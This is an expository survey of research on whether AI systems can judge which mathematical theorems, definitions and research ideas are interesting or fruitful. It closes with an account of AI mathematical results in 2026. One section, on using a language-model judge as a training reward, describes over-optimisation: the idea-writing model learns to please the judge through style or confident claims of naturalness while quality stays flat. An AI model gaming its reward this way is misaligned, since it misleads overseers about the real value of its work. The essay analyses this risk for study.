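Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues tried to discover a good measure of how interesting mathematics is automatically, instead of writing one by hand. They built an environment called FERMAT, in which a program develops a theory through a sequence of actions on a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems. Nine kinds of action create definitions, four create conjectures, and others call an automatic prover. For example, the program can start with "x times z equals y", add "there is a z such that", and get "x divides y".

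Their method, EvoAbstract, has a language model write short programs that score how interesting each concept is, and these scores guide the next action. After testing the scoring programs, the model writes variations on the best ones. Every few rounds it also extracts useful pieces of code that later programs can reuse. The test is how many items from a preset list a program reaches in 60 seconds. The averages were:

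| How the program scored concepts | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Starting from a number system with 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Five HR measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Comprehensibility alone | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Evolved programs, no reusable pieces | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

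AM lacked this comparison, which shows that the scoring matters. Starting from arithmetic, EvoAbstract reached nearly three times as many items as comprehensibility, the best of the hand-written measures. Most of the gain came from evolving the programs, since the version without reusable pieces did better from two of the three starting points. The HR measures combined did worse than comprehensibility alone.

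However, the list was compiled in hindsight. For number theory, it held 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, and the program earned one point for each one it reached. Primes are in the textbook because people have found them useful for more than two thousand years. If the program had invented an equally important new concept, it would have earned no points, the same as for "special prime". A program that stored the textbook's list could also earn every point without judging anything. The scoring programs evolved on the same list used for their final marks, so part of the improvement may be specific to that list.

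The programs found addition, divisibility and primes, but few of the conjectures on the list. The best-scoring programs rated equality too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements. By the time a run reached primes, the network had usually grown too large for the program to do much with them.

### Conjectures from language models

Language models can write conjectures about almost any area of mathematics, so filtering them matters much more. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) gives figures for two earlier systems. In one, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini wrote 792 conjectures, with code to test them, about *soluble groups* (groups built up in stages from commutative ones). About 420 were distinct, and only 40 of those survived the search for counterexamples. The other system, LeanConjecturer, wrote over 12,000 statements in Lean, of which about 3,700 were valid and too hard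 for a simple automatic prover.

Surviving a search for counterexamples is weak evidence that a conjecture is worthwhile. "Every soluble group has an identity element" would survive any such search, because having an identity element is part of the definition of a group.

In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wanted conjectures as important as the Riemann hypothesis and had GPT Pro write 20 candidates. They translated each one into Lean and checked that Lean accepted the statement, that Mathlib did not already settle it, and that an automatic tool could not prove it. All 20 passed this filter, including C012, which they describe as "not a single conjecture" but a collection of research directions, and C017, which is a list of three directions.

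The Lean statements explain how this could happen. For C012, the claim given to Lean was roughly that anything with the labels "C012.object_class", "C012.proxy_object" and "C012.invariant.0" also has the label "C012.relation". Apparently nothing connects these labels to each other or to any mathematics, so no tool could prove the claim. Wong and colleagues counted the failure to prove it as a good sign. GPT Pro, acting as a critic, had given both C012 and C017 only 2 out of 10 for importance and novelty, so in this case a language model's ratings were more useful than the formal checks.

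Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Moonshine*, concentrate on a single conjecture, which their system modelled on an older one in algebra, the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns maps from a space to itself, and whether a map that never sends two nearby points to the same place can still do so with distant ones. On a line it can't, since a function that is always increasing never repeats a value. In a plane it can, because the map may wrap around and overlap itself. Moonshine's conjecture is that a simple kind of neural network, with one hidden layer, never does this if its *Jacobian determinant* is positive everywhere. (This determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point.)

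The conjecture's difficulty depends on how many units the hidden layer has. If the number equals the dimension of the space, the proof takes a few lines. With one more unit, Moonshine found two different proofs, each with a different language model. Chen and Jiang leave all larger numbers open. The small cases are not very strong evidence for the conjecture, because networks with many units can imitate almost any smooth map over a limited region, including one that wraps around. If the conjecture is true, networks that imitate such a wrapping map must always break the condition somewhere outside that region.

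A conjecture can also lose its value quickly. *PatternMiner* (2026) describes a system that trains small models on mathematical examples and turns the patterns they learn into conjectures. After the paper was submitted, OpenAI settled a conjecture, and its solution covered one of the paper's results.

### The Birch test

The *Birch test*, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch, is a proposed standard for deciding when AI has made a real mathematical discovery. He (2025), in *Mathematics*, gives three conditions:

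- *Automatic:* no person chooses the data, the literature or the algorithm.
- *Interpretable:* the result means something to a human expert.
- *Non-trivial:* the result matters to other researchers.

In He's view, nothing had passed by November 2025. Three discoveries had arguably come close: a formula about knots, a pattern in number theory called murmurations, and some unstable solutions of the Euler equations for fluids.

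Das argues that the conjecture-writing system HypothesiX meets the conditions. HypothesiX used GPT-5 to produce 78 conjectures about primes, and Das examines one group of them in detail. The task for that group was to give a simple but non-trivial inequality between the number of primes and the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. HypothesiX responded by defining a new function.

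A conjecture from HypothesiX gives an upper bound on the number of twin-prime pairs whose smaller member is at most x. The bound uses a number Q that is divisible by 6 and has no repeated prime factor. For each remainder r such that neither r nor r + 2 shares a factor with Q, the primes up to x that leave remainder r on division by Q are counted, as are those that leave remainder r + 2, and the smaller count is kept. B_Q(x) is the sum of these smaller counts. The conjecture is that, for every such Q and every x ≥ 7, the number of pairs is at most B_Q(x) + 2.

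Das tested this for Q = 30 and Q = 210 with x up to a million, found no exceptions, and wrote that current methods could not prove it. But the conjecture is false for Q = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 and x = 13. The only prime up to 13 that does not divide Q is 13, and its neighbours 11 and 15 both share a factor with Q, so B_Q(13) = 0. The conjecture would then allow at most two pairs, but there are three: 3 and 5, 5 and 7, and 11 and 13.

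The function still has value. Das proves a weaker inequality, with a constant that depends on Q, and several other properties of the function. But the mistake shows that a large numerical test can be weak evidence if it varies the wrong quantity. The test found no counterexample in a million values of x, although the conjecture can be refuted by hand using a single larger value of Q.

It is also debatable whether the discovery was automatic, since Das chose the topic and which of the system's answers to study. The hardest condition to check is that the result should matter. Das proposes scoring this by converting a conjecture's text into a list of numbers and measuring how far it lies from a group of known conjectures. But a small change of wording can make a true statement false or an important one trivial. Some other systems use a language model to score conjectures instead. *Guiding AI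 Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build on One Another* (2026), for example, uses a scale on which the lowest mark for interest means few people would care.

Das's main argument for the new function is that it could lead to a new *sieve method*, a way of estimating how many primes of a certain kind there are. Number theorists would have to judge whether that is likely, and the best evidence would be a theorem that someone proves with it.

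## Can the worth of a theorem or definition be predicted before it is used?

Lenat and Colton wrote the rules in AM and HR by hand, and Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved the rules in FERMAT against a list of textbook items. Another approach is to measure many properties of a theorem or definition as soon as someone has written it, then check which properties match what mathematicians single out. One popular candidate is compression, based on the idea that a definition is worth having if it makes mathematics as a whole shorter.

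### Definitions that pay for themselves

Suppose writing down a definition takes 40 symbols and each use of the new word saves 10. After n uses, the net saving is 10n − 40 symbols, which is zero when n = 4 and 960 when n = 100.

This account fits Lipton's pair of definitions well. Number theorists constantly use "prime", which replaces a fairly long condition. "Special prime" never shortens a statement, because anyone can write "3" instead.

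But the saving depends on which text we count. A worthless definition would also save 960 symbols across a hundred trivial theorems about it, so only text that somebody wanted anyway should count.

Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, propose compression as a goal for AI systems that make conjectures. They want a small library of theorems from which many provable statements follow within a fixed number of steps. This goal doesn't reward joining a hundred theorems with "and", because the joint statement is about as long as the separate ones. Nor does it reward adding an ugly variant of a known theorem, which brings few new statements within reach. For definitions, they say that a new symbol is already useful if it occurs more than once. That is right when writing the definition takes about as many symbols as each use saves,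 but if the definition takes 40 symbols and each use saves 10, it takes five uses to save space overall.

Bengio and Whitammer acknowledge that this goal takes too much computation to calculate directly. They suggest estimating it from how, and how often, other proofs use a theorem, which can't be done until the theorem has been used. The goal itself is also questionable, since most provable statements are about as dull as "A and A" and being close to many of them isn't obviously a merit.

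Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that the mathematics people value is the part that definitions and theorems can shorten. Their main example is decimal notation. Writing 999,999 as a row of ones takes 999,999 symbols. Adding symbols for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 reduces this to 54, nine of each of the six symbols. A few names, each built from the one before, greatly shorten every large number. Aksenov and colleagues prove that this fails for arbitrary strings of letters. If the number of names grows only polynomially with their length, some strings can be shortened by no more than a constant factor.

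Mathlib, like decimal notation, lets short expressions stand for very long ones. Aksenov and colleagues compared the written length of each entry with its length after replacing every defined term and cited result with its full text, down to Lean's basic vocabulary. The typical written length stays at roughly 50 to 120 tokens however many layers of definitions and results an entry rests on, while the expanded length about doubles with each layer. The longest expansion is about 10^104 symbols.

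### Where compression goes wrong

Aksenov and colleagues suggest two scores for how interesting an entry is. One is its expanded length divided by its written length. The other is the length of its proof divided by the length of its statement. They also raise some of the best objections to both.

One Mathlib entry is 7 tokens long and expands to about 10^48 symbols. This gives it a huge first score, even though it is only an abbreviation that refers to deep material. Rewarding an AI system for this score could also push it towards abstraction for its own sake.

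The second score would be high for the statement that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols, when k is large. In a suitable system, the length of any proof of this statement is at least proportional to the square root of k. If k is 10^100, the statement is still short, but its proof needs something like 10^50 symbols. Anyone can write such a statement for each large k, and few people would care about most of them. A simpler example is a theorem that gives the ten-thousandth digit of π, which takes a few words to state and a long calculation to prove. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines, so this score would rank the theorem about the digit far above Euclid's.

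Judging definitions by compression is also a problem, because Aksenov and colleagues got little compression when they kept only Mathlib's definitions as abbreviations, without its theorems and lemmas. Presumably most of the shortening comes from citing a result instead of repeating its proof.

A new definition can also make proofs harder to find, which a count of symbols doesn't measure. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, point out that new abstractions shorten proofs but give a prover more options at each step. If a prover has 10 options per step and the shortest proof takes 12 steps, a blind search covers about 10^12 possibilities. If a new definition adds one option per step and cuts the proof to 10 steps, the search shrinks to 11^10, or about 26 billion. If the definition doesn't help with this proof, the search grows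 to 11^12, about three times its original size. A library full of definitions that each help occasionally could therefore be worse than a smaller one.

Aksenov and colleagues propose giving extra credit to entries that other valuable entries rely on. Counting uses alone would not be enough. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that the second most used entry in the library, with 69,580 uses, is the fact that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result, is not in the top 100. Lean inserts about three-quarters of the links between entries automatically, so a high count often reflects how Lean works more than it reflects the mathematics.

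### Testing scores against what people single out

Aksenov and colleagues left a systematic comparison between their scores and human judgement to future work. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, made a comparison of this kind for 237,115 theorems in Mathlib. Instead of asking mathematicians for ratings, Gangloff looked for traces of what they value:

- *Marked:* 3,205 theorems that contributors list as main results at the top of a file
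- *Listed:* theorems on four lists kept alongside Mathlib, including one of 100 famous theorems and one of undergraduate topics
- *Named:* 1,684 theorems whose documentation calls them by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem"

The three groups overlap very little, so a pattern that appears in all of them probably doesn't come from one group's habits.

Gangloff then measured 15 features that are available as soon as someone has proved a theorem. They include the length of the statement, the ratio of proof length to statement length, the longest chain of earlier results underneath the theorem, and how evenly the proof draws on several subfields. Others measure how much the theorem differs from earlier ones and how improbable its wording is according to a language model. Gangloff converted each feature to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so that a long proof in algebra competes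 only with other proofs in algebra. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + ... + w₁₅ × feature₁₅

For example, suppose there are only two features, the depth of the chain with weight 2 and the number of explicit arguments with weight −1. A theorem at the 90th percentile for depth and the 40th for arguments scores 2 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.4. One at the 50th and 20th percentiles scores 0.8. Gangloff used logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the singled-out theorems from the rest, and tested them on files left out of the fitting.

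The measure of success is the *AUROC*, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen singled-out theorem above a randomly chosen other one. Suppose two singled-out theorems score 0.9 and 0.4, and three others score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The singled-out theorem scores higher in five of the six pairs that contain one of each kind, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

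| Used to rank theorems | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use only | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 early features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Early features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

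The ratio of proof length to statement length carries information, but much less than the 15 features together. Adding later use to the early features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Theorems scored higher if they had a long proof relative to their statement, rested on a deep chain of results from several subfields, and differed from what came before.

These figures are good enough to sort theorems roughly, but not to pick out individual ones. Contributors marked only about 1.4 percent of the theorems. In a subfield of 10,000 theorems with the same proportion marked, an average marked theorem would have more than 2,000 unmarked ones ranked above it.

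The language-model judge, Qwen2.5-32B, rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each result, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. Gangloff hid the theorems' names from it. When the judge was also given the proof, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems and better on the lists. Gangloff attributes its lead on the lists to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. That knowledge doesn't help with a result nobody has seen before. This judge and a second one, Llama-3.1-70B, date from 2024, so current models may do better.

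A model might also have succeeded by memorizing papers in its training data. To check this, Gangloff used the score and the judge to guess which results were stated in the introductions of 1,418 research papers posted after the models' release. Both did better on these papers than on older ones, so memorization doesn't explain their success.

### How much of the judgement is shared

Gangloff also asked whether the three groups value the same things. One can fit a single set of shared weights to all three and see how much accuracy each group loses by using them instead of its own:

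share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

For marked theorems, the shared weights score 0.758 and the group's own weights score 0.783. Counting only the amount above 0.5, the shared weights achieve 0.258/0.283, or 91 percent, of what the group's own weights do. The figure is 99 percent for the lists and 98 percent for named theorems. Giving each subfield its own weights didn't improve the predictions, although one might expect algebraists and probabilists to look for different things.

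This is much more agreement than Inglis and Aberdein found when they gave 112 mathematicians the same proof, but it concerns groups, in which individual differences mostly average out. Gangloff did find stable personal tastes among 500 prolific authors. Gangloff split each author's papers in half and measured how the author departed from the common weights in each half. These departures had an average correlation of 0.15 to 0.27 between halves from the same author, compared with 0.01 between halves from two different authors.

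The shared weights partly carried over to other formal libraries. In Metamath, an older library with a different logic, they predicted the list of 100 famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). But they did worse than guessing, at 0.416, on results whose names don't refer to a person. Most of those are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which has a short proof near the bottom of the library. Mathematicians use these laws constantly, so a result can be very fruitful and still get a low score.

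### Being singled out and being used

Someone may mark a theorem because it is the result a file builds up to, or list it because it is easy to teach. Neither is the same as leading to further mathematics. Gangloff reports that later use adds nothing when predicting which theorems people single out. This doesn't mean that the early features predict which theorems people will use.

A better test of usefulness is whether later authors cite a particular result. Gangloff collected sentences that refer to a numbered result in an earlier paper, such as "Theorem 3.2 of [12]", and found 4,244 papers in which later authors had cited some results but not others. Within each paper, the features alone predicted which results were cited with an AUROC of 0.569, the judge alone reached 0.591, and the two together reached 0.601. A predictor that used only whether a result was in the introduction and whether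 its authors called it a theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma did slightly better, at 0.625. Adding the features and the judge raised this by 0.025.

The test was harder than the one on Mathlib because informal proofs leave most of their dependencies unstated, so several of the best features were missing. Authors also influence the outcome, since many readers see only the introduction. Still, these figures are not far above guessing, and they are the closest the study comes to forecasting a theorem's fruitfulness.

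### Choosing among close variants

An AI system that produces one theorem can usually produce many versions of it. Along with "there are infinitely many primes", it might offer "there is a prime greater than 1,000", which is a special case, or "infinitely many numbers are prime or a product of two primes", which is weaker. A supervisor has to decide which version to keep.

Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of theorems that people had singled out, and kept the variants that an automatic prover could prove. This produced 1,467 groups, each with one original theorem and several variants. Excluding trivial rewordings, the score ranked the original theorem first in 62 percent of groups, compared with 45 percent for the judge and 26 percent for a random choice.

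Almost all of this success came from features that measure how well a language model can predict a statement after reading the preceding part of the file. Contributors write that part to lead up to the theorem they have chosen, so it reveals which statement is the real theorem. When Gangloff removed these features, the score picked the real theorem in 33 percent of groups, compared with 21 percent by chance (both figures include the trivial rewordings).

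Even that small advantage was misleading, because the score mostly reflected how the language model builds each type of variant. Gangloff next fitted the weights with one type of variant left out, also removed the counts of arguments, and tested the score on the type left out. Guessing would pick the real theorem in 50 percent of pairs. The real theorem scored higher than a weaker version in 55 percent of pairs and higher than a generalisation in 56 percent, but higher than a special case in only 16 percent.

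The leak would be worse with AI-made work, because a system that writes both a theorem and the pages before it can make any theorem look like the natural next step.

### Why definitions are harder

Gangloff repeated the analysis on 43,306 definitions, of which contributors list 2,735 as main definitions. The early features reached an AUROC of only 0.609, compared with 0.677 for later use, whereas for marked theorems they had done far better than later use. The judge scored 0.549, which is close to guessing. Weights fitted on theorems were almost useless for definitions, with an AUROC of 0.522.

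Gangloff concludes that people value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they enable. This helps explain the difference. A theorem comes with a proof, which shows how much earlier mathematics it needed and which subfields it connects. A definition comes with much less. In Lean, the definition of "prime" has only a type, which marks it as a property of whole numbers, and a value, which is the condition itself. "Special prime" has the same type and a similar kind of condition. The definition of "prime" doesn't include the theorems that make it worth having.

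In a second test, Gangloff tried to predict which of 7,577 Mathlib definitions that existed on 1 July 2024 would be among the most used about two years later. Once a definition's use in July 2024 was known, its other early features didn't improve the prediction. They also didn't clearly help to predict which definitions' use would grow fastest. A supervisor could therefore roughly sort AI-made theorems on the day they arrive, but would do better to keep a new definition provisionally and see whether anyone uses it.

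This is a single study, and Mathlib holds mostly established mathematics, so the result does not show that nobody can judge a definition early. Someone who adds compactness to Mathlib knows that topologists settled on the open-cover definition long ago, and so is not judging a new concept. Even later use predicted the main definitions only moderately well, which suggests that contributors also have other reasons for listing a definition as a main one.

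More importantly, Gangloff designed the features for theorems and reused them for definitions. None of them measures the merits a reader could have seen in the Legendre symbol in 1798, or how much a definition would shorten earlier proofs. To test whether such shortening predicts use, one could take every definition added to Mathlib in a given month, calculate how many symbols it would have saved in the proofs already there, and see whether the definitions that saved the most were the ones people went on to use.

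## How well do language models judge which ideas are worth pursuing?

The language model Gangloff used as a judge did little better than guessing on definitions, but it dated from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Nobody seems to have compared current models with mathematicians at judging new definitions. The closest evidence is on competition problems and research proposals (mostly about AI), and the results depend heavily on which models the researchers tested.

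### Competition problems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared people with 12 models, the most recent being GPT-5. They recruited 63 people online who had studied some mathematics at college. Each person rated ten problems, drawn from a set of 18 based on American school contests, for interest and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100. A separate group of 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad answered a survey that included questions about what makes a problem interesting.

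The models predicted the online group's average ratings well. The squared correlation between a model's averages and the group's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. When Mishra and colleagues split the people into random halves, the squared correlation between the two halves' averages was 0.72, so the best models did about as well as another group of people would. However, one of the 18 problems was "What is 28 + 13?", which is easy to recognize as dull.

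The models did worse at matching how widely people's opinions varied. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model asked three times answers 50 each time. The averages are equal, but the model's ratings would have to move by an average of 20 points to match the people's. By this measure, GPT-5's ratings were 21.2 points from people's, while two halves of the human group were 9.5 apart. The closest single model was the small Mistral 7B, at 12.4. Pooling the answers of three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3 reduced the distance to 9.1. The spread matters to a supervisor because a definition that half the experts love and half dismiss could get the same middling score as one that everybody finds mediocre.

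The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting didn't match people's well either. The olympiad competitors rated how much factors such as a simple and elegant statement make a problem interesting, and for every factor their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers when asked 50 times. The reasoning models' ratings of interest also closely followed their ratings of difficulty, with a squared correlation of 0.9 or more, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people.

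The most worrying result for a supervisor comes from a small pilot in which people rated AI-written problems. The model that agreed with them best had ratings that correlated with theirs at only 0.34 (about 0.11 when squared), which could have been due to chance. A model that judges human-written mathematics well may therefore do much worse on AI-written mathematics.

None of these participants took part as research mathematicians. Gangloff cites a 2026 analysis by Quaresma and Graziani of a survey about interesting theorems in geometry. Surveys like this could let researchers test models against something closer to expert opinion.

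### Judging an idea before anyone has tried it

In an early study, *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) had GPT-4 write research ideas for more than 100 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society, each idea tailored to the person rating it. The leaders rated over 4,400 ideas for interest, with an average of 2.40 out of 5. The most common rating was 1, but about a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5. Gu and Krenn also based some ideas on pairs of concepts that a separate program predicted would become highly cited. The leaders found these slightly less interesting than ideas based on random pairs, although the difference may have been due to chance.

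An interesting idea can still fail when somebody tries it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with ideas for new ways to prompt language models. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si and colleagues then gave 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from AI and 19 from humans, chosen at random within a topic the researcher knew. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

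| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

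The researchers had changed only details of the experiments, so they were testing much the same ideas that the first reviewers had read. Reviewers who saw an idea on paper often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers who saw the results could check whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. Even the novelty score of the AI ideas fell by a point, although testing an idea doesn't change how new it is. For most of the measures, an idea's score on paper was a poor predictor of its score after testing. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting on paper tended to seem less exciting than the others once they had been tested.

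The judges in both stages were people, so this is a problem for anyone who judges ideas on paper, not only for language models. The result also covers only one 2024 model and one kind of research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) covers six newer models and more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and compares the proposals with papers that researchers in those areas later published in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals lower. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. So the newer models' proposals still looked better than they were likely to perform, but this time the experts noticed, although nobody carried out the proposals.

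### Models and experts in 2026

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested language models as judges of AI safety research. Ten researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept 92 pairs for which a researcher felt confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, chose that proposal 60 percent of the time, and no other model was clearly better than guessing.

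The order of the proposals was part of the trouble, since swapping them changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred proposal by up to 25 percentage points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests 14 models on 502 questions with two possible answers, finds the same problem in many of them. It counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it in both orders, so random guessing scores 25 percent and always picking the first option scores 0.

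Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though their instructions warned against this. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

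*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that model-written reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. This bias is especially a problem for checked mathematics, because a judge that mostly looks for errors has little to add once Lean has confirmed a theorem.

Models do much better when they can try things out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research. Each proposed experiments, and a separate AI system ran them on one graphics processor and reported the results. Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt using about 17 hours of computing, compared with the expert's 40. That is a 2.3-fold advantage, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, the best models' advantage had been doubling about every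 three months since December 2025.

These results are compatible with the poor scores on *TASTE*. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that give quick, measurable feedback, so a model could recover from a bad first guess. The judges in *TASTE* had only the text of two proposals, which is closer to the position of someone reading a new definition. Baig and colleagues also did not test Opus 5.5, which might do better than Fable 5 did.

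### Training a model to have taste

Researchers can train a model specifically to judge ideas instead of prompting a general-purpose one. What it learns depends on what they train it to predict.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a language model judge to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles and abstracts alone. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. On mathematics papers, the training raised the accuracy of one mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B, from 79.9 to 89.7 percent. GPT-5.4, without the training, scored 84.8 percent. The trained judge also did well on papers from 2025, newer than any in its training data.

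*TastyBench*, an early research update from 2025, found that models were quite bad at predicting how fast papers gather citations. Tong and colleagues' judge did much better, but they made the task easier by choosing pairs of papers with a clear difference. Training still helped the judge when it compared papers on similar topics, which suggests that it had learned more than which topics are popular.

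The bigger problem is that citations are a poor measure of how fruitful a definition is. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first. Groupoids, for instance, were slow to win wide support. A very successful concept can also stop being cited. Number theorists use the Legendre symbol constantly, but they rarely cite Legendre's 1798 book for it.

Other projects use different targets. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict the scores reviewers gave machine-learning papers for sound methods. These scores measure something closer to correctness than to fruitfulness. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to learn the preferences of one researcher at a time. The system scores each proposal on six criteria, including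 novelty, generality and depth, and uses 15 comparisons from a researcher to estimate how much weight that person gives each criterion.

Suppose proposal A scores two points higher than B for novelty but one point lower for generality. A researcher who weights the two equally prefers A, since 2 − 1 = 1. A researcher who gives generality three times the weight of novelty prefers B, since 2 − 3 = −1. Fan and colleagues found disagreements of this sort among seven quantum computing researchers, some of whom preferred opposite proposals from the same pair. A model trained on such a group's combined preferences would learn a compromise that might suit none of them.

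### When the judge becomes the reward

A biased judge does limited harm if a supervisor only uses it to sort finished work. It is more dangerous as a training reward, because the system that writes the ideas then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

Tong and colleagues used their judge to train a second model. That model wrote several research ideas in response to a paper, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won, and training made the model more likely to write ideas like those that won most often.

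Suppose the model writes four equally good ideas, and the judge slightly prefers the style of one of them. That idea wins all three of its comparisons and gets the maximum reward of 1. The reward depends only on which idea wins, so a slight preference for style counts as much as a large difference in quality. Changing an idea's style is also far easier than improving the idea. Over many rounds, the model can learn to write in a familiar style, or to claim confidently that a definition is natural and unifies several fields, without its definitions getting any better. AI researchers call this *over-optimisation*, meaning that the score keeps rising after the quality it was supposed to measure has stopped improving.

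It is hard to tell how much of this happened in Tong and colleagues' experiment. After training, the larger of their two idea-writing models beat its original version in 81.5 percent of comparisons. When they repeated the training with a judge that had never learned to predict citations, the figure was still 73 percent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what the judge had learned about citations. Perhaps even the untrained judge could recognise a promising idea, or perhaps language models tend to favour the same things, so that a model trained to do well with one judge also does well with others. The comparisons can't show which explanation is right, because the final judges were also language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro). As Tong and colleagues point out, nobody carried out the ideas. An experiment like Si and colleagues' would show whether the trained model's ideas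 were actually better.

If an AI system for mathematics were trained with rewards from one of the reasoning models that Mishra and colleagues tested, it would probably produce harder problems, but not necessarily more interesting ones. Training on a single judge's preferences can also make a system's ideas more alike. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 critique that lists this loss of diversity among the weaknesses of current AI research systems. Unusual concepts that most experts undervalue, as they once undervalued groupoids, would be among the first to disappear.

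## What has AI added to mathematics besides proofs?

Experiments that use models as judges give only indirect evidence about whether AI can produce fruitful mathematics. By December 2026, there was also a year of real results to examine.

An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, and Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. OpenAI solved ten more major problems in August and released its Navier–Stokes proof in September. On 6 October it published 372 further results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a faster way to multiply matrices (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the primes are distributed. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP (Aaronson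 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). This means that calculating the permanent of a square table of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than calculating a similar quantity, the determinant.

All of these answered questions that people had already asked. Mathematicians had to analyze the proofs in detail to find out whether the answers came with new concepts or methods.

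### Unit distances: a strategy that others took up

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid contains many such pairs if its spacing is chosen well. In a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edges has four neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight neighbours. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into unit distances. A distance of √5 gives 8 neighbours, √(5 × 13) = √65 gives 16, and √(5 × 13 × 17) = √1,105 gives 32, but each extra prime lengthens the distance and so requires a bigger grid. In 1946 Erdős used this idea to get slightly more than n unit distances. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above 0 the number of unit distances is at most n^(1+ε) once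 n is large.

OpenAI's model proved that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Erdős had used a grid, whose points are the numbers a + bi with a and b integers, and more and more primes. The AI proof instead keeps the set of primes fixed and uses larger and increasingly complicated number systems, of the kind for which Kummer and Dedekind needed ideals.

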